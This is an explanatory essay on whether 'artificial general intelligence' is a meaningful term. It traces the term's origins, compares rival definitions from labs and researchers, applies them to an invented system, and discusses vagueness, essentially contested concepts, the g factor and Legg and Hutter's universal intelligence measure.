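# Is "AGI" a Meaningful Term? The Dispute over Artificial General Intelligence as a Category

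## What does "AGI" mean, and where did the term come from?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system, hypothetical or claimed, with roughly the breadth of ability that humans have. The stated mission of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Google DeepMind is also working toward AGI, and Melanie Mitchell (2024), a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, found the term in the United Kingdom's National AI Strategy and in US government documents. Yet people who use the term do not agree on what would count as reaching AGI. Helen Toner, who works on AI policy, noted in 2026 that serious people had claimed in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026 that AGI had arrived, while others still thought it was a decade or more away. Some of this disagreement is about what today's machines can do, and some is about what the term means.

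### Narrow AI, general-purpose AI and superintelligence

Narrow AI is a system built for one kind of task, such as playing chess, recognizing zip codes or filtering spam. For decades the only AI that worked was narrow, although the field's founders had aimed to build machines with general intelligence. Herbert Simon predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1970, Marvin Minsky predicted a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. He said it would "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight," a list that includes physical and social tasks.

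Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, blurred the line between narrow and general. They learn by predicting the next word in a text, a specialized task, but people use them to draft letters, write software and plan holidays. Such a system is usually called general-purpose AI, which means that it can be used for many tasks but not necessarily that it matches people at them. When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, it was below human level in most ways but, in Toner's view, "general" in a sense that no AI had been before language models. She thinks "AGI" stopped being useful around then. People kept using it and coined a second term that sounds almost the same.

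Superintelligence means AI far more capable than humans in most or all domains. Many people now confuse it with AGI. In George Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026), Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, complains that much talk of AGI is really about superintelligence, or about whether a machine is conscious or has a soul. How many things a system can do is separate from how well it does them. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but can do nothing else, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Agüera y Arcas concludes that AI became general some years ago, with language models. Most definitions of AGI, however, require both breadth and some level of ability, and the required level varies.

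### Where the name came from

The ambition behind "AGI" is as old as the field of AI, but the term came some forty years later. In a 1950 paper, Alan Turing raised the question of whether a machine could rival human thought, but he did not use the term "artificial general intelligence," as Erika Johnson of the University of California San Diego points out. The term was also not a candidate at the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where the scientists who launched AI research argued over what to call it. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, Mitchell describes a choice between "artificial intelligence" and "complex information processing."

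The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland wrote for a conference on molecular nanotechnology in November 1997. Gubrud worried about machines that could build weapons and copies of themselves without human labor. He argued that two rival powers with such machines would each feel pressure to arm first and strike first. He thought advanced AI could create the same danger by removing a limit on how fast a country can arm, which is that people get tired, make mistakes and work limited hours. Gubrud defined "advanced artificial general intelligence" as systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed," that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that can be used wherever industry or an army would otherwise need a human mind. His examples include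 running a mine, piloting an airplane and planning a battle. The systems did not have to resemble brains or be conscious, as long as they could replace human brains in such tasks.

Gubrud expected such machines to exceed the human level. A computer that reasons as well as a person also works without breaks, calculates far faster and looks things up instantly, and a second one does not need twenty years of schooling. "Merely to reproduce human intelligence is thus probably to surpass human capability," he wrote. The boundary between AGI and something beyond it was therefore already uncertain in the earliest known definition.

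The phrase spread from a separate coinage around 2002, when the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin needed a title for a book they were editing on approaches to powerful, broadly capable AI. Their working title was "Real AI," but Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he knew it was too controversial. In an interview with MIRI, *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), he said this was because narrow AI is real AI too. He emailed friends for ideas, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence." Goertzel thought it lacked "a certain pizazz" but found nothing better. He learned about Gubrud's paper only some years later.

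The futurist Ray Kurzweil used a rival name, "strong AI," for much the same idea. Goertzel and Pennachin disliked it, partly because it implied that systems like Deep Blue, IBM's champion chess computer, were weak, which seemed needlessly rude. The philosopher John Searle had already used "strong AI" for a thesis about minds, which Goertzel summarizes as the claim that whatever behaves as if it has a mind does have one. Goertzel also acknowledged faults in the name he chose. He wrote that no real system will be totally general, since each will be better at some problems than at others, and that nobody has a totally clear idea of what intelligence is. But he liked that the name echoed the "g factor," the general ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure.

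Goertzel and Pennachin's *Artificial General Intelligence* appeared in 2007, according to its copyright page, though Goertzel remembers 2005. In the preface, they wrote that the research they had collected had never had a name and that they were now giving it one. They conceded that "general intelligence" was not fully well defined but held that it had a "clear qualitative meaning." They described an AGI system as one that would have some self-understanding and control over itself, solve complex problems in many contexts, and learn to solve problems it had not known about when it was built.

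In their opening chapter, *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, Pennachin and Goertzel describe a program that can solve "a variety of complex problems in a variety of different domains" and that runs itself, "with its own thoughts, worries, feelings, strengths, weaknesses and predispositions." Read strictly, this excludes a program that can solve such problems but has no worries or feelings. They also treat learning as essential. The General Problem Solver, a program from the early decades of AI, split a goal into smaller and smaller subgoals until simple rules of thumb could deal with each one. It could solve puzzles such as the Towers of Hanoi, but Pennachin and Goertzel deny that these were general problems, because the program learned nothing in solving them.

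Small workshops were already meeting under titles such as "Human-Level Intelligence," but Goertzel and Pennachin rejected that name in the preface. Human ability varies greatly from task to task, and the two editors could not see how to define a human level for machines designed very differently. Nearly all the companies that later adopted "AGI" nevertheless went back to comparing machines with humans.

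In 2007 "AGI" was the name of a kind of research as much as of a machine. Wang and Goertzel, introducing a later volume on the field's foundations, described AGI as research and development that treats intelligence as a general-purpose capability, and they counted the precise definition of AGI among the field's research questions. A field can make progress without settling such a question, as biology has without an agreed definition of life. A company that sets out to build AGI, and makes promises about what it will do when AGI is near, has more need to know what counts as AGI.

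### A return to the goal, or a slight on colleagues?

AI researchers from that time remember the new name differently. Pennachin and Goertzel complained that work on general intelligence had a bad reputation, as if it were an attempt at perpetual motion. Mitchell told Scientific American that the term caught on among researchers frustrated by projects like Deep Blue. They felt that colleagues who trained computers to win games had lost sight of the original goal of broadly capable, humanlike machines, and "AGI" was a way to return to it. Joanna Bryson, now a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Germany, recalls the term as "a pejorative." She says it arbitrarily divided computer scientists into those doing meaningful work and those supposedly wasting their time on limited problems.

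The founding texts support both readings. Pennachin and Goertzel called AGI the "original focus" of the field, which is Mitchell's reading almost word for word. They also said that AGI, not narrow AI, should be its primary focus, and a specialist in chess programs or medical diagnosis would likely have read that as a demotion. However, the editors had passed over "Real AI" and "strong AI," which would have given more offense.

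The dispute is about facts as well as manners. Pennachin and Goertzel thought that solving narrow problems separately contributes less to building a whole mind than most of their colleagues believed, because the best design for an ability on its own is often the wrong design for that ability within a larger system. Bryson replies that many narrow projects, including game-playing, later helped to advance machine intelligence. Later events support her side more than theirs. The systems that first led many people to ask whether AGI had arrived came out of next-word prediction, while the contributors to the 2007 volume were mostly pursuing other designs. But OpenAI, which built the best known of those systems, had said for years that AGI was its goal, so the pursuit of general intelligence also deserves some of the credit.

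### OpenAI's definitions

The most quoted definition of AGI is OpenAI's first, from its April 2018 Charter: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." Unlike the 2007 chapter, this definition does not mention worries, feelings, or learning, and its measure is the labor market. OpenAI also made a commitment that depends on the term. If a safety-conscious rival came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping.

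The company has since used other wordings. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, written after the launch of ChatGPT, defines AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans," with no reference to work or money. METR's *AGI*, a briefing from an organization that tests AI systems, also lists a financial definition of $100 billion in profits, which press reports attributed to OpenAI and Microsoft. In April 2026, *Our principles*, by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), restated the mission to make AGI benefit everyone but did not define the term.

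### What the definitions disagree about

Legg, who had suggested the name, co-wrote Google DeepMind's *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), which describes AGI as "AI that's at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks." Demis Hassabis, who runs the company, has a more demanding definition. Toner quotes him as wanting "a system that can exhibit all the cognitive capabilities humans can," and Mitchell quotes a slightly looser version, in which AGI "should be able to do pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do." François Chollet, who created the ARC series of puzzle tests for AI, defines AGI without comparing it to people. Toner quotes him as calling it "a system that can efficiently acquire new skills outside of its training data." In its own briefing, METR reserves the term for AI that can take over "the vast majority of non-physical work"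 and do it as well as an expert would, even on complicated projects that run for months.

Several of these sentences compare the machine with "humans" without specifying which humans. An average adult, a competent professional and the world's best specialist differ widely in ability, and a machine may surpass the first years before the last. Minsky compared machines with the average person, while METR compares them with experts. Gubrud compared machines with the brain itself, in complexity and speed, but later definitions instead compare what people and machines can do. Hassabis's wording raises another difficulty, since no single person has all the cognitive capabilities that humans have. A machine that had them all would have a wider range than any individual who has ever lived, and it is doubtful whether "human level" would be the right description.

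The range of tasks has shrunk since Minsky's day. In 1988 robotics researchers formulated what is now called Moravec's paradox: tasks that people find easy are often hard for machines, and the other way round. Computers could do difficult mathematics, but robots failed at opening doors and doing laundry. According to Mitchell, in Scientific American, the common definitions then stopped including physical tasks. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and later the ability to do whatever a person can do at a computer with an Internet connection. She reads the "most" in OpenAI's Charter as excluding the physical work that robots will not manage for some time. On this account, the definition of AGI moved closer to what machines could already do, even as the machines improved. A defender of the newer definitions could answer that greasing a car was never a good sign of intelligence, since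 people don't think less of a mathematician who cannot do it.

The words "economically valuable" also exclude a lot. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), which sorts existing definitions of AGI and draws on feminist and social science scholarship, argues that these definitions treat AGI as a technical topic while making unstated choices about values. OpenAI's phrase is a fair example. A nanny's work is economically valuable in the ordinary sense, but a parent's unpaid care for the same child may not be. Anyone applying the Charter's definition has to decide whether such care counts before measuring anything.

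The definitions also differ, less importantly, on whether the machine must match people or exceed them. OpenAI requires it to "outperform" humans or be "smarter" than they are, while Google DeepMind requires only that it match them. If Gubrud was right, this hardly matters in practice, because a machine that equals a person in quality will usually exceed people in speed and numbers. The share of tasks it must be able to do matters far more. "Most" can mean just over half. METR's "vast majority" must be a good deal higher, although METR gives no figure, and Hassabis requires "all".

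The deepest disagreement is over what sort of property AGI is. OpenAI's Charter, Google DeepMind and METR all focus mainly on what a system gets done. Researchers at Google DeepMind led by Meredith Ringel Morris chose this approach deliberately in 2023, when they drew up a scheme for grading AI systems. Morris told Scientific American that how a model produces its results is an important scientific question, but that she and her colleagues wanted to focus on what it can demonstrably do. Their tasks did include learning new skills. For Chollet, only learning matters, so a machine that had memorized the answers to every existing exam would get perfect marks without being AGI. Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers, argues similarly in Musser's article that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a human being, would have read far less, and would still learn and reason better.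 Only the Charter and the 2007 chapter include autonomy, and only the chapter includes thoughts and feelings. Gubrud had set consciousness aside as irrelevant ten years before the chapter.

The differences between these definitions mattered little while AI was far from meeting any of them. Toner points out that if machines had advanced evenly, from the level of a mouse to a chimpanzee to a person, they might have met all the definitions at about the same time. But progress has been jagged. Systems are superhuman at some tasks and weak at others that people find easy, so a system can meet one definition long before it meets another.

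### An invented system, and eight verdicts

A hypothetical system shows how widely the verdicts can differ. It beats most professionals at 70% of the computer tasks that take a person less than a day. However, it cannot retain what it learns on a job from one month to the next, and it does no physical work.

Whether the system meets the definition in OpenAI's Charter depends on how much of the economy consists of short computer tasks. Suppose that physical work makes up 40% of all economically valuable work, computer projects longer than a day make up 20%, and shorter computer tasks make up the remaining 40%, and that the system wins at none of the long projects. It then outperforms people at 70% of the short tasks, or 28% of all the work, which is well short of "most." If physical work is excluded, as some readers of the definition would prefer, the share rises to 28 out of 60, or about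 47%, and the system still narrowly fails. It would pass half only if short computer tasks made up more than 71% of the work that counts (50 divided by 70). It would also have to be highly autonomous, which is doubtful if someone has to give it a new task every day.

Google DeepMind's definition excludes physical work, but it doesn't specify whether to count tasks by number or weight them by value. A six-month project is one task, while an office completes hundreds of short tasks in the same period, so nearly all cognitive tasks are short when counted by number. By that count, the system beats people at close to 70% of cognitive tasks and qualifies as AGI, but it reaches 47% and does not qualify when tasks are weighted by value, as in the calculation above.

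| Definition | Is the invented system AGI? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Gubrud, *Nanotechnology and International Security* | No | Running a mine or a factory takes longer than a day, and the system could not take a person's place there |
| Pennachin and Goertzel | No | Intelligence, for them, includes building on past experience; the system's self-direction and feelings are unknown |
| OpenAI, Charter | No | It wins at 28% of valuable work, or 47% without physical work |
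| OpenAI, later wording | Unclear | "Smarter" comes with no test; the scores favor yes, the missing memory favors no |
| Dragan and colleagues, Google DeepMind | Yes by number of tasks, no by value | The unit of counting |
| Hassabis, as Toner quotes him | No | People learn over months, and one missing capability is enough |
| Chollet, as Toner quotes him | Unclear | Scores record skills the system already has, not how efficiently it gains new ones |
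| METR | No | It cannot do months-long projects, and 70% of short tasks is not the vast majority of non-physical work |

The two verdicts are unclear for different reasons. More facts would help in Chollet's case, because an experiment could show whether the system can learn an unfamiliar skill from a handful of examples within an afternoon, even if it later loses that skill. No experiment would settle whether the system is "generally smarter than humans," because two people could know everything about it and still weigh its strengths against its missing memory differently.

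Different improvements to the system would change different verdicts. Suppose it gained a lasting memory and could learn from month to month, while its scores and one-day limit stayed the same. This would remove the plainest objection under Hassabis's definition and the main one under Pennachin and Goertzel's, although they would still want to know whether it directs itself. The Charter's figure would remain 28%. If the system instead had no lasting memory but gained a robot body that outperformed people at 70% of physical work, the Charter's figure would double to 56%, a majority, and autonomy would be the only remaining question under that definition. Hassabis, Google DeepMind and METR would have no reason to change their verdicts, because their definitions don't include physical work. A company that built the memory and a company that built the body could therefore both report a large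 step toward AGI, and each could cite a published definition to deny that the other had made any progress.

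## Does a vague term have to be meaningless?

Critics of the term "AGI" often run together four complaints: that it is vague, ambiguous, incoherent or essentially contested. These are different faults, and a word can have most of them and still mean something. But eight definitions can lead to such different conclusions about one machine that perhaps "AGI" means nothing. A critic named Mueller, quoted in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), calls it "a meaningless concept, an emperor with no clothes." Mitchell (2024) writes in *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence* that AI researchers disagree about "whether it means anything coherent at all."

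### Four complaints and how to test them

A term is vague if it has borderline cases. In *Vagueness* (2003), Varzi gives the example of "bald": Picasso was clearly bald, the Count of Monte Cristo clearly was not, and for some people there is no right answer. A definition of AGI is vague if we could know everything relevant about a system and still be unable to say whether it qualifies. The test assumes full information because many cases are hard only for lack of it. The invented system was one of these under Chollet's definition, but under OpenAI's "generally smarter than humans" the question would remain unsettled even with all the facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on vagueness calls cases of this second kind absolute borderline cases. One of its examples is a two-headed man who loses one head, since no further inquiry would establish whether he has been decapitated.

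An ambiguous term has several meanings, each of which may be precise. A term is ambiguous if the same sentence can be plainly true in one sense and plainly false in another. "ChatGPT was AGI in 2022" is true if AGI requires only breadth, as Agüera y Arcas holds, and false if it requires the ability to take over months-long projects, as METR holds. The word "able" can be ambiguous too. A commenter on *The term AGI is almost useless at this point*, a post about Toner's essay, asked when humans first became able to design a moon rocket. The usual answer is the 1960s, but one could also say the Stone Age, since people's brains were already good enough, or never, since no one person shut in a room with a notepad could do it. People who ask what an AI system is "able" to do may have any of these three senses in mind.

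A definition is incoherent if it contradicts itself, so that nothing could satisfy it, and showing this means deriving the contradiction. None of the definitions in the table above appears to contradict itself, although a LessWrong forum post, *What Russell's Paradox Can Tell Us*, calls human-level intelligence "a logical impossibility." Even Hassabis's definition, which requires all human cognitive capabilities, does not combine incompatible abilities, because a large enough group of people collectively has them all.

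In a post quoted in 4gravitons' *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term* (2025), the philosopher Shannon Vallor raises a different objection, comparing general intelligence to phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. The idea of phlogiston was coherent, but chemists gave it up because no such substance existed. Vallor's objection therefore depends on facts about intelligence and cannot be settled by examining the word more closely.

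The last complaint is that AGI is essentially contested. This applies if competent speakers who know the facts and understand each other's meanings still disagree over how to use the term because it carries praise.

### One more task

The best-known argument that vague words lead to absurdity is the sorites paradox, usually credited to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC. Its name comes from the Greek for "heap." If one grain of wheat is not a heap, and adding one grain never turns a non-heap into a heap, then a million grains are not a heap either.

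We can build the same argument for AGI with a fixed list of 10,000 tasks that covers everything people do at a computer, and an imaginary row of AI systems, each of which has mastered one more task than the one before it.

1. A system that has mastered none of the tasks is not AGI.
2. If a system that has mastered none is not AGI, then a system that has mastered one is not AGI.
3. If a system that has mastered one is not AGI, then a system that has mastered two is not AGI.
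4. The same step repeats until it reaches the system that has mastered all 10,000 tasks.
5. Therefore, a system that has mastered all 10,000 tasks is not AGI.

Each step looks harmless, because it is hard to believe that learning to fill in one more kind of form could turn a machine into AGI. But the conclusion is absurd to anyone who would accept mastery of the whole list as AGI. The argument also works in reverse. If a system that can do all 10,000 tasks is AGI, and losing one task never changes that, then a system that can do nothing is also AGI.

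According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), the sorites argument requires a series ordered along a dimension that decides whether the word applies, with small differences between neighbors and a clear case at each end. For AGI, the ordering is questionable because real AI systems do not form a single ordered series. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) argues that excellent performance on one type of task does not guarantee broad abilities beyond it. Two systems could therefore each master 6,000 tasks and have few in common. Whoever builds the series has to choose the order of the tasks, and a different order may put the borderline cases in a different place. Baldness is complicated in a similar but milder way, since it depends on where the hairs are as well as how many there are.

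The sorites paradox does not show that "AGI" is meaningless. Anyone who dismisses "AGI" because of it would also have to dismiss "tall," "old" and "blue." Most philosophers who study vagueness reject the conclusion that all vague words are incoherent or apply to nothing, partly because people use such words successfully all the time. They assume instead that the argument contains a mistake, but they disagree about where it is.

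### One hidden line or many possible lines

Epistemicists hold that vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can find. On their view, one step in the argument is false, because there is some number of tasks, perhaps 8,314, at which a system becomes AGI. Timothy Williamson, a leading defender of the theory, thinks that how speakers use a word fixes its boundary, but in a way too complicated for anyone to work out. Someone who calls a system just past the boundary "AGI" is right by luck and does not know that it is AGI.

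The novelist Robin Sloan wrote in January 2026 much as an epistemicist would. Sloan (2026), in *AGI is here (and I feel fine)*, declared that AGI had arrived but that "when exactly it arrived, we'll never know," and joked about which company's product had crossed the line first. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, suggested in an August interview, *OpenAI's Joshua Achiam* (Achiam and Jaffee, 2026), that society may already have entered an AGI era without fully recognizing it. His suggestion differs from epistemicism because people may later recognize what they overlooked, whereas an epistemicist thinks the exact crossing point will stay hidden.

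Epistemicism, the view that a vague term has an exact boundary we cannot know, is hard to believe even for "heap," as its defenders admit, and harder for "AGI." Countless people have used "heap" for centuries, but "AGI" is a few decades old, and the companies and researchers who use it contradict one another. It is difficult to see how their usage could determine an exact number of tasks. If it did, the boundary could also move when usage changed. A machine could have become AGI without anyone improving it, because people stopped counting physical tasks.

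Supervaluationists think a vague word has no hidden boundary, and people could acceptably draw the line in many places. A statement is true if it is true wherever the line is acceptably drawn, false if it is false in every such case, and neither if the answer depends on the line. This also answers the sorites. The claim that no single task ever makes the difference is false, because some task does wherever the line is drawn. But which task it is depends on the line, so nobody can identify one step as the mistake.

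Suppose that the only acceptable thresholds for AGI are 8,000, 9,000 and 9,900 tasks, and that AI systems reach them in 2030, 2033 and 2041. "AGI existed in 2029" is then false, and "AGI existed by 2041" is true. "AGI existed in 2035" is neither true nor false, because systems have reached two of the thresholds by then but not the third. It is true that AGI arrived in some year from 2030 to 2041, but it is not true of any particular year that AGI arrived then. An epistemicist would think that one year is correct and that nobody can learn which.

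Supervaluationism seems to fit "AGI" better, because people have written down many of the rival places to draw the line. However, they disagree about which ones are acceptable, and some of the definitions use a different scale altogether. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) compares Google DeepMind's levels of performance, a battery of tests based on human psychology, and Chollet's measure of how efficiently a system learns, and writes that these are three different quantities rather than three estimates of the same one.

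Aguilera Briones then considered the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, he found that the claim held only under performance-based definitions. It failed under the three approaches just mentioned, and he could not settle it under economic definitions without evidence that AI was replacing workers. He chose and scored the definitions himself, and nobody has yet independently repeated the exercise, but his result supports the view that "AGI" is ambiguous as well as vague. The philosopher Toby Ord notes both problems in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026). Different people mean different things by the word, and even one person's meaning is usually too vague to determine the year in which a system met it.

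### The fuzzy cloud and the drive to the Bay Area

Toner points out that "love," "justice" and "freedom" are fuzzy but useful, and she objects to "AGI" because of how close AI has come to it. She describes AGI as a "fuzzy cloud" of many related ideas. When all working AI was narrow, those ideas lay in roughly the same direction, toward far more capable and more general machines, so a listener could tell roughly what a speaker meant. By 2026, AI systems had met some definitions of AGI and fallen well short of others, which put them inside the cloud, with the ideas in different directions around them. One person who says "AGI" may mean o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, with access to tools. Another may mean AI that could run civilization without humans, and a third may mean a conscious copy of the human brain. Toner thinks the word does harm by letting these three people believe they are discussing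 the same thing, and she would replace it with more specific terms.

Ord also compares AGI to a cloud, but he does so to defend the term. In his analogy, hikers see a mountain that rises into the clouds and plan their climb, bringing rope for the part with poor visibility and cameras for the top. The mist thickens so gradually that they cannot tell when they enter the cloud, yet later they all agree that they are above it. The idea of being "inside the cloud" made sense throughout, although it was more useful for planning the climb than it is in the mist. For Ord, AGI is the cloud and superintelligence is the clear air above it. A commenter on the post *AGI is Here* makes a similar argument about a house, which can be treated as a point on the map from across the city but not from its own yard.

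Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, compares the pursuit of AGI to driving from New York to the Bay Area. The passengers all agree to head west at first, but they argue more about their exact destination as they get closer, when they have to specify whether they are going to San Francisco or San Jose. The Bay Area is still a real place even though they disagree about where in it to go.

Irving's comparison is a good reply to Mueller but a weaker one to Toner, who never claimed that AGI was nothing. Irving and Toner both accept that a rough word can guide people from far away and that disputes grow as they approach. Toner takes these disputes as a reason to stop using the word. Irving's comparison suggests they are to be expected near any large destination, and that the passengers need only be more specific.

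Which of them is right depends on how far apart the definitions are. A driver who reaches San Francisco is also close to San Jose, so a vague plan adds an hour at most. If a system that met one definition of AGI soon met the rest, disputes over the definition would matter just as little. But a lasting memory and a robot body each brought the invented system closer to some definitions and not to others. Toner's view therefore seems more accurate for now, since AI is much better at some tasks than others and could meet the different definitions many years apart. The Bay Area comparison would be more apt if progress on one kind of task usually brought progress on the others.

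### Is "AGI" an essentially contested concept?

The philosopher W. B. Gallie introduced the idea of an essentially contested concept in 1956. Standard examples include democracy, social justice and the Christian life. Gallie set seven conditions for such a concept. It must credit someone with a valued achievement. The achievement must have several parts, and people must be able to rank those parts differently. What counts as the achievement must be open to revision as circumstances change. Each side must know that others dispute its use of the word, and must defend that use against theirs. All sides must look back to an original example whose authority they accept, as Christians look back to Christ. Their rivalry must plausibly help to sustain or improve the achievement.

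Gallie used the last two conditions to exclude concepts that are "radically confused," a phrase quoted in the encyclopedia article *Essentially contested concept*. Without a shared example, people may only be using one word for unrelated things.

Aguilera Briones applies Gallie's account to AGI and finds that it partly fits. "Intelligence" is a term of praise, it has many parts, people revise it as new cases appear, and those who use it in rival ways know that they disagree. He leaves open whether they share an original example. He predicts from this partial fit that better evidence about what AI can do will not end the dispute by itself. His best evidence is from 2023, when a research team claimed to see "sparks" of AGI in an early version of a leading model. He writes that people largely agreed about what the model did but argued over whether it counted as general intelligence.

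The shared example is the hardest condition for "AGI" to meet. No machine can serve as the example, because there is no system that everyone accepts as AGI. The best candidate is the human mind. Chollet could claim that the most impressive thing about people is how quickly they learn, while OpenAI, going by its Charter, could claim that it is how much valuable work they do. That is a dispute of Gallie's kind, and *Unsocial Intelligence* supports this reading by tracing definitions of AGI to incompatible values. But it is mainly a dispute about intelligence, which is much older than the term "AGI." Many of the other disagreements can be explained without a theory of contested concepts, because they are about details that people have left unspecified but could specify, such as whether "humans" means average adults or experts, or whether to count tasks by number or by value.

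AGI only partly meets Gallie's final condition, that rivalry improves the achievement. Some writers defend arguments about the meaning of "privacy" on these grounds, because the arguments help the concept adapt to new technology. Disputes over AGI have likewise encouraged researchers to build tests that a machine cannot pass by memorizing answers, but they have also let companies choose whichever definition makes their products look best. "AGI" therefore has many senses, several of which include a contested idea of intelligence. Little should depend on the label "essentially contested" in any case, since *Essentially Contested Concepts* (Pennanen, 2021) concludes that attempts to prove that such concepts exist have arguably failed, and that the phrase has itself become ambiguous.

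### Pointing a direction and setting a date

A vague word can give people a general direction and identify clear cases. A spam filter is not AGI under any definition in use, and we can say so without a sharp boundary. A government could sensibly fund research on the risks of AGI while the nearest candidates were still far from the borderline. In Aguilera Briones's terms, people can coordinate around a vague word but cannot use it to adjudicate, which means giving a yes-or-no verdict that rival parties must accept.

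A forecast of when AGI will arrive can be scored only if people can decide whether a system counts as AGI. Two forecasters who both predict AGI by 2035 may be predicting different events, and if AI is only a borderline case by then, nobody can score either forecast. Both forecasts would be clearly right if the best systems of 2035 met every definition of AGI, and clearly wrong if those systems met none.

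A duty that depends on the term "AGI" also requires a decision about whether the term applies. AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* argues that a company's declaration of AGI would be "not an actionable event," because it would not bring a sudden change in AI or its effects. Vagueness is a separate reason for the same conclusion. For example, OpenAI has promised to stop competing with a rival that is close to AGI. In a borderline case, OpenAI could deny that the rival was close, and the rival could insist that it was, without either lying or misusing the word.

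Legislatures often have to make vague words precise. "Adult" is vague, so voting laws set an age. *Mapping justice as a plural and contested concept in human–computer interaction* (2026) describes how people in politics discuss, negotiate and vote on contested concepts until they have a working meaning, which they then write into law. Companies could do the same for AGI by naming a test in a contract, or a panel to decide. The parties' duties would then depend on the test or the panel, so deleting "AGI" from the contract would not change them.

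## Is general intelligence a single thing that a machine can have?

The "general" in AGI suggests that one ability accounts for success at many different tasks, and that a machine could have more or less of it. Psychologists have looked for such an ability in people for more than a century, and computer scientists have tried to define one for machines. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who led AI research at Meta for years, thinks no such ability exists in machines or people.

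### The g factor

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman found that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others. Later researchers found the same pattern in mental tests. People with large vocabularies tend to be better than average at mental arithmetic, shape puzzles and repeating lists of digits. A correlation measures how strong such a link is. It is 0 if scores on one test are no guide to scores on the other, and 1 if they rise and fall in perfect step.

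Spearman asked whether a single hidden factor, which he called g, could explain all the correlations. Suppose that every pair of tests in a set correlates at 0.49. A factor that correlates at 0.7 with each test would produce these correlations, because 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. It would account for 49% of the variation in scores on each test, and the other 51% would come from luck and from skills that only that test requires. In real test results, the correlations vary from pair to pair, and g typically accounts for a little under half of the variation in scores.

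A factor only summarizes correlations, and very different mechanisms can produce the same correlations, as Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916. Suppose the mind has 1,000 small skills that vary independently from person to person, and each test draws on a random 490 of them. Any two tests then share about 240 skills, and their scores correlate at 240/490, or about 0.49. A psychologist who analyzed these scores would extract the same g as before, although nobody has a general ability. Researchers still disagree about which kind of explanation is right for people.

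Whatever causes it, g describes differences between people. If everyone did equally well on each test, scores would not correlate and there would be no g, but people would be no less capable. Goertzel liked that "AGI" echoed g, but g does not measure how many kinds of task a person can do, and most definitions of AGI require that breadth.

### A score over every possible environment

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, defined intelligence without mentioning people at all. Shane Legg, who had suggested the name "AGI," and Marcus Hutter began with the informal idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They turned it into a formula:

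Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- **π** is the agent, meaning any rule for choosing the next action on the basis of everything that has happened so far. It could be a program or a person at a keyboard.
- **μ** is an environment, such as a game or a puzzle. It responds to each action with an observation and a reward.
- **E** is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
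- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- **K(μ)** is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it.
- **2^(−K(μ))** is the weight that the environment receives. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
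- **Σ** means that the weighted rewards are added up, and **Υ**, the Greek letter upsilon, is the resulting score.

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter gave simpler ones more weight because they wanted to reward agents for preferring simple explanations. Someone asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 is expected to answer 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next.

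Two environments can show how the sum works. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed. Suppose the game lasts 100 rounds, each correct guess gives a reward of 0.01, and the shortest description of the game takes 5 bits. The other environment is one game of chess, which takes 15 bits to describe and gives a reward of 1 for a win. With these bit counts, which are invented and smaller than real ones would be, the coin game has a weight of 1/32 and chess has a weight of 1/32,768.

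A chess computer wins at chess but guesses randomly about coins, so it earns about 0.33 in the coin game. Its score is 0.33/32 + 1/32,768, or about 0.0103. A simple learning program always loses at chess, but it soon learns that "one head" is the best guess and earns 0.48 in the coin game. Its score is 0.48/32, or 0.0150. The learner scores higher, as Legg and Hutter intended, because they thought that even a very basic learner should rate above Deep Blue, which was useless at everything but chess.

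Nobody can calculate an agent's full score, because finding the shortest description of an environment would require knowing which shorter programs ever finish running, and no general method can determine that. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) traces this difficulty to the halting problem. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes a version that researchers can run, because the original is unsuitable for testing real systems. Legg and Hutter accepted this limitation, but pointed out that mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no pattern of any kind, although nobody can check for every pattern. This is a fair reply, since a definition can be clear even if we can only estimate whether something meets it.

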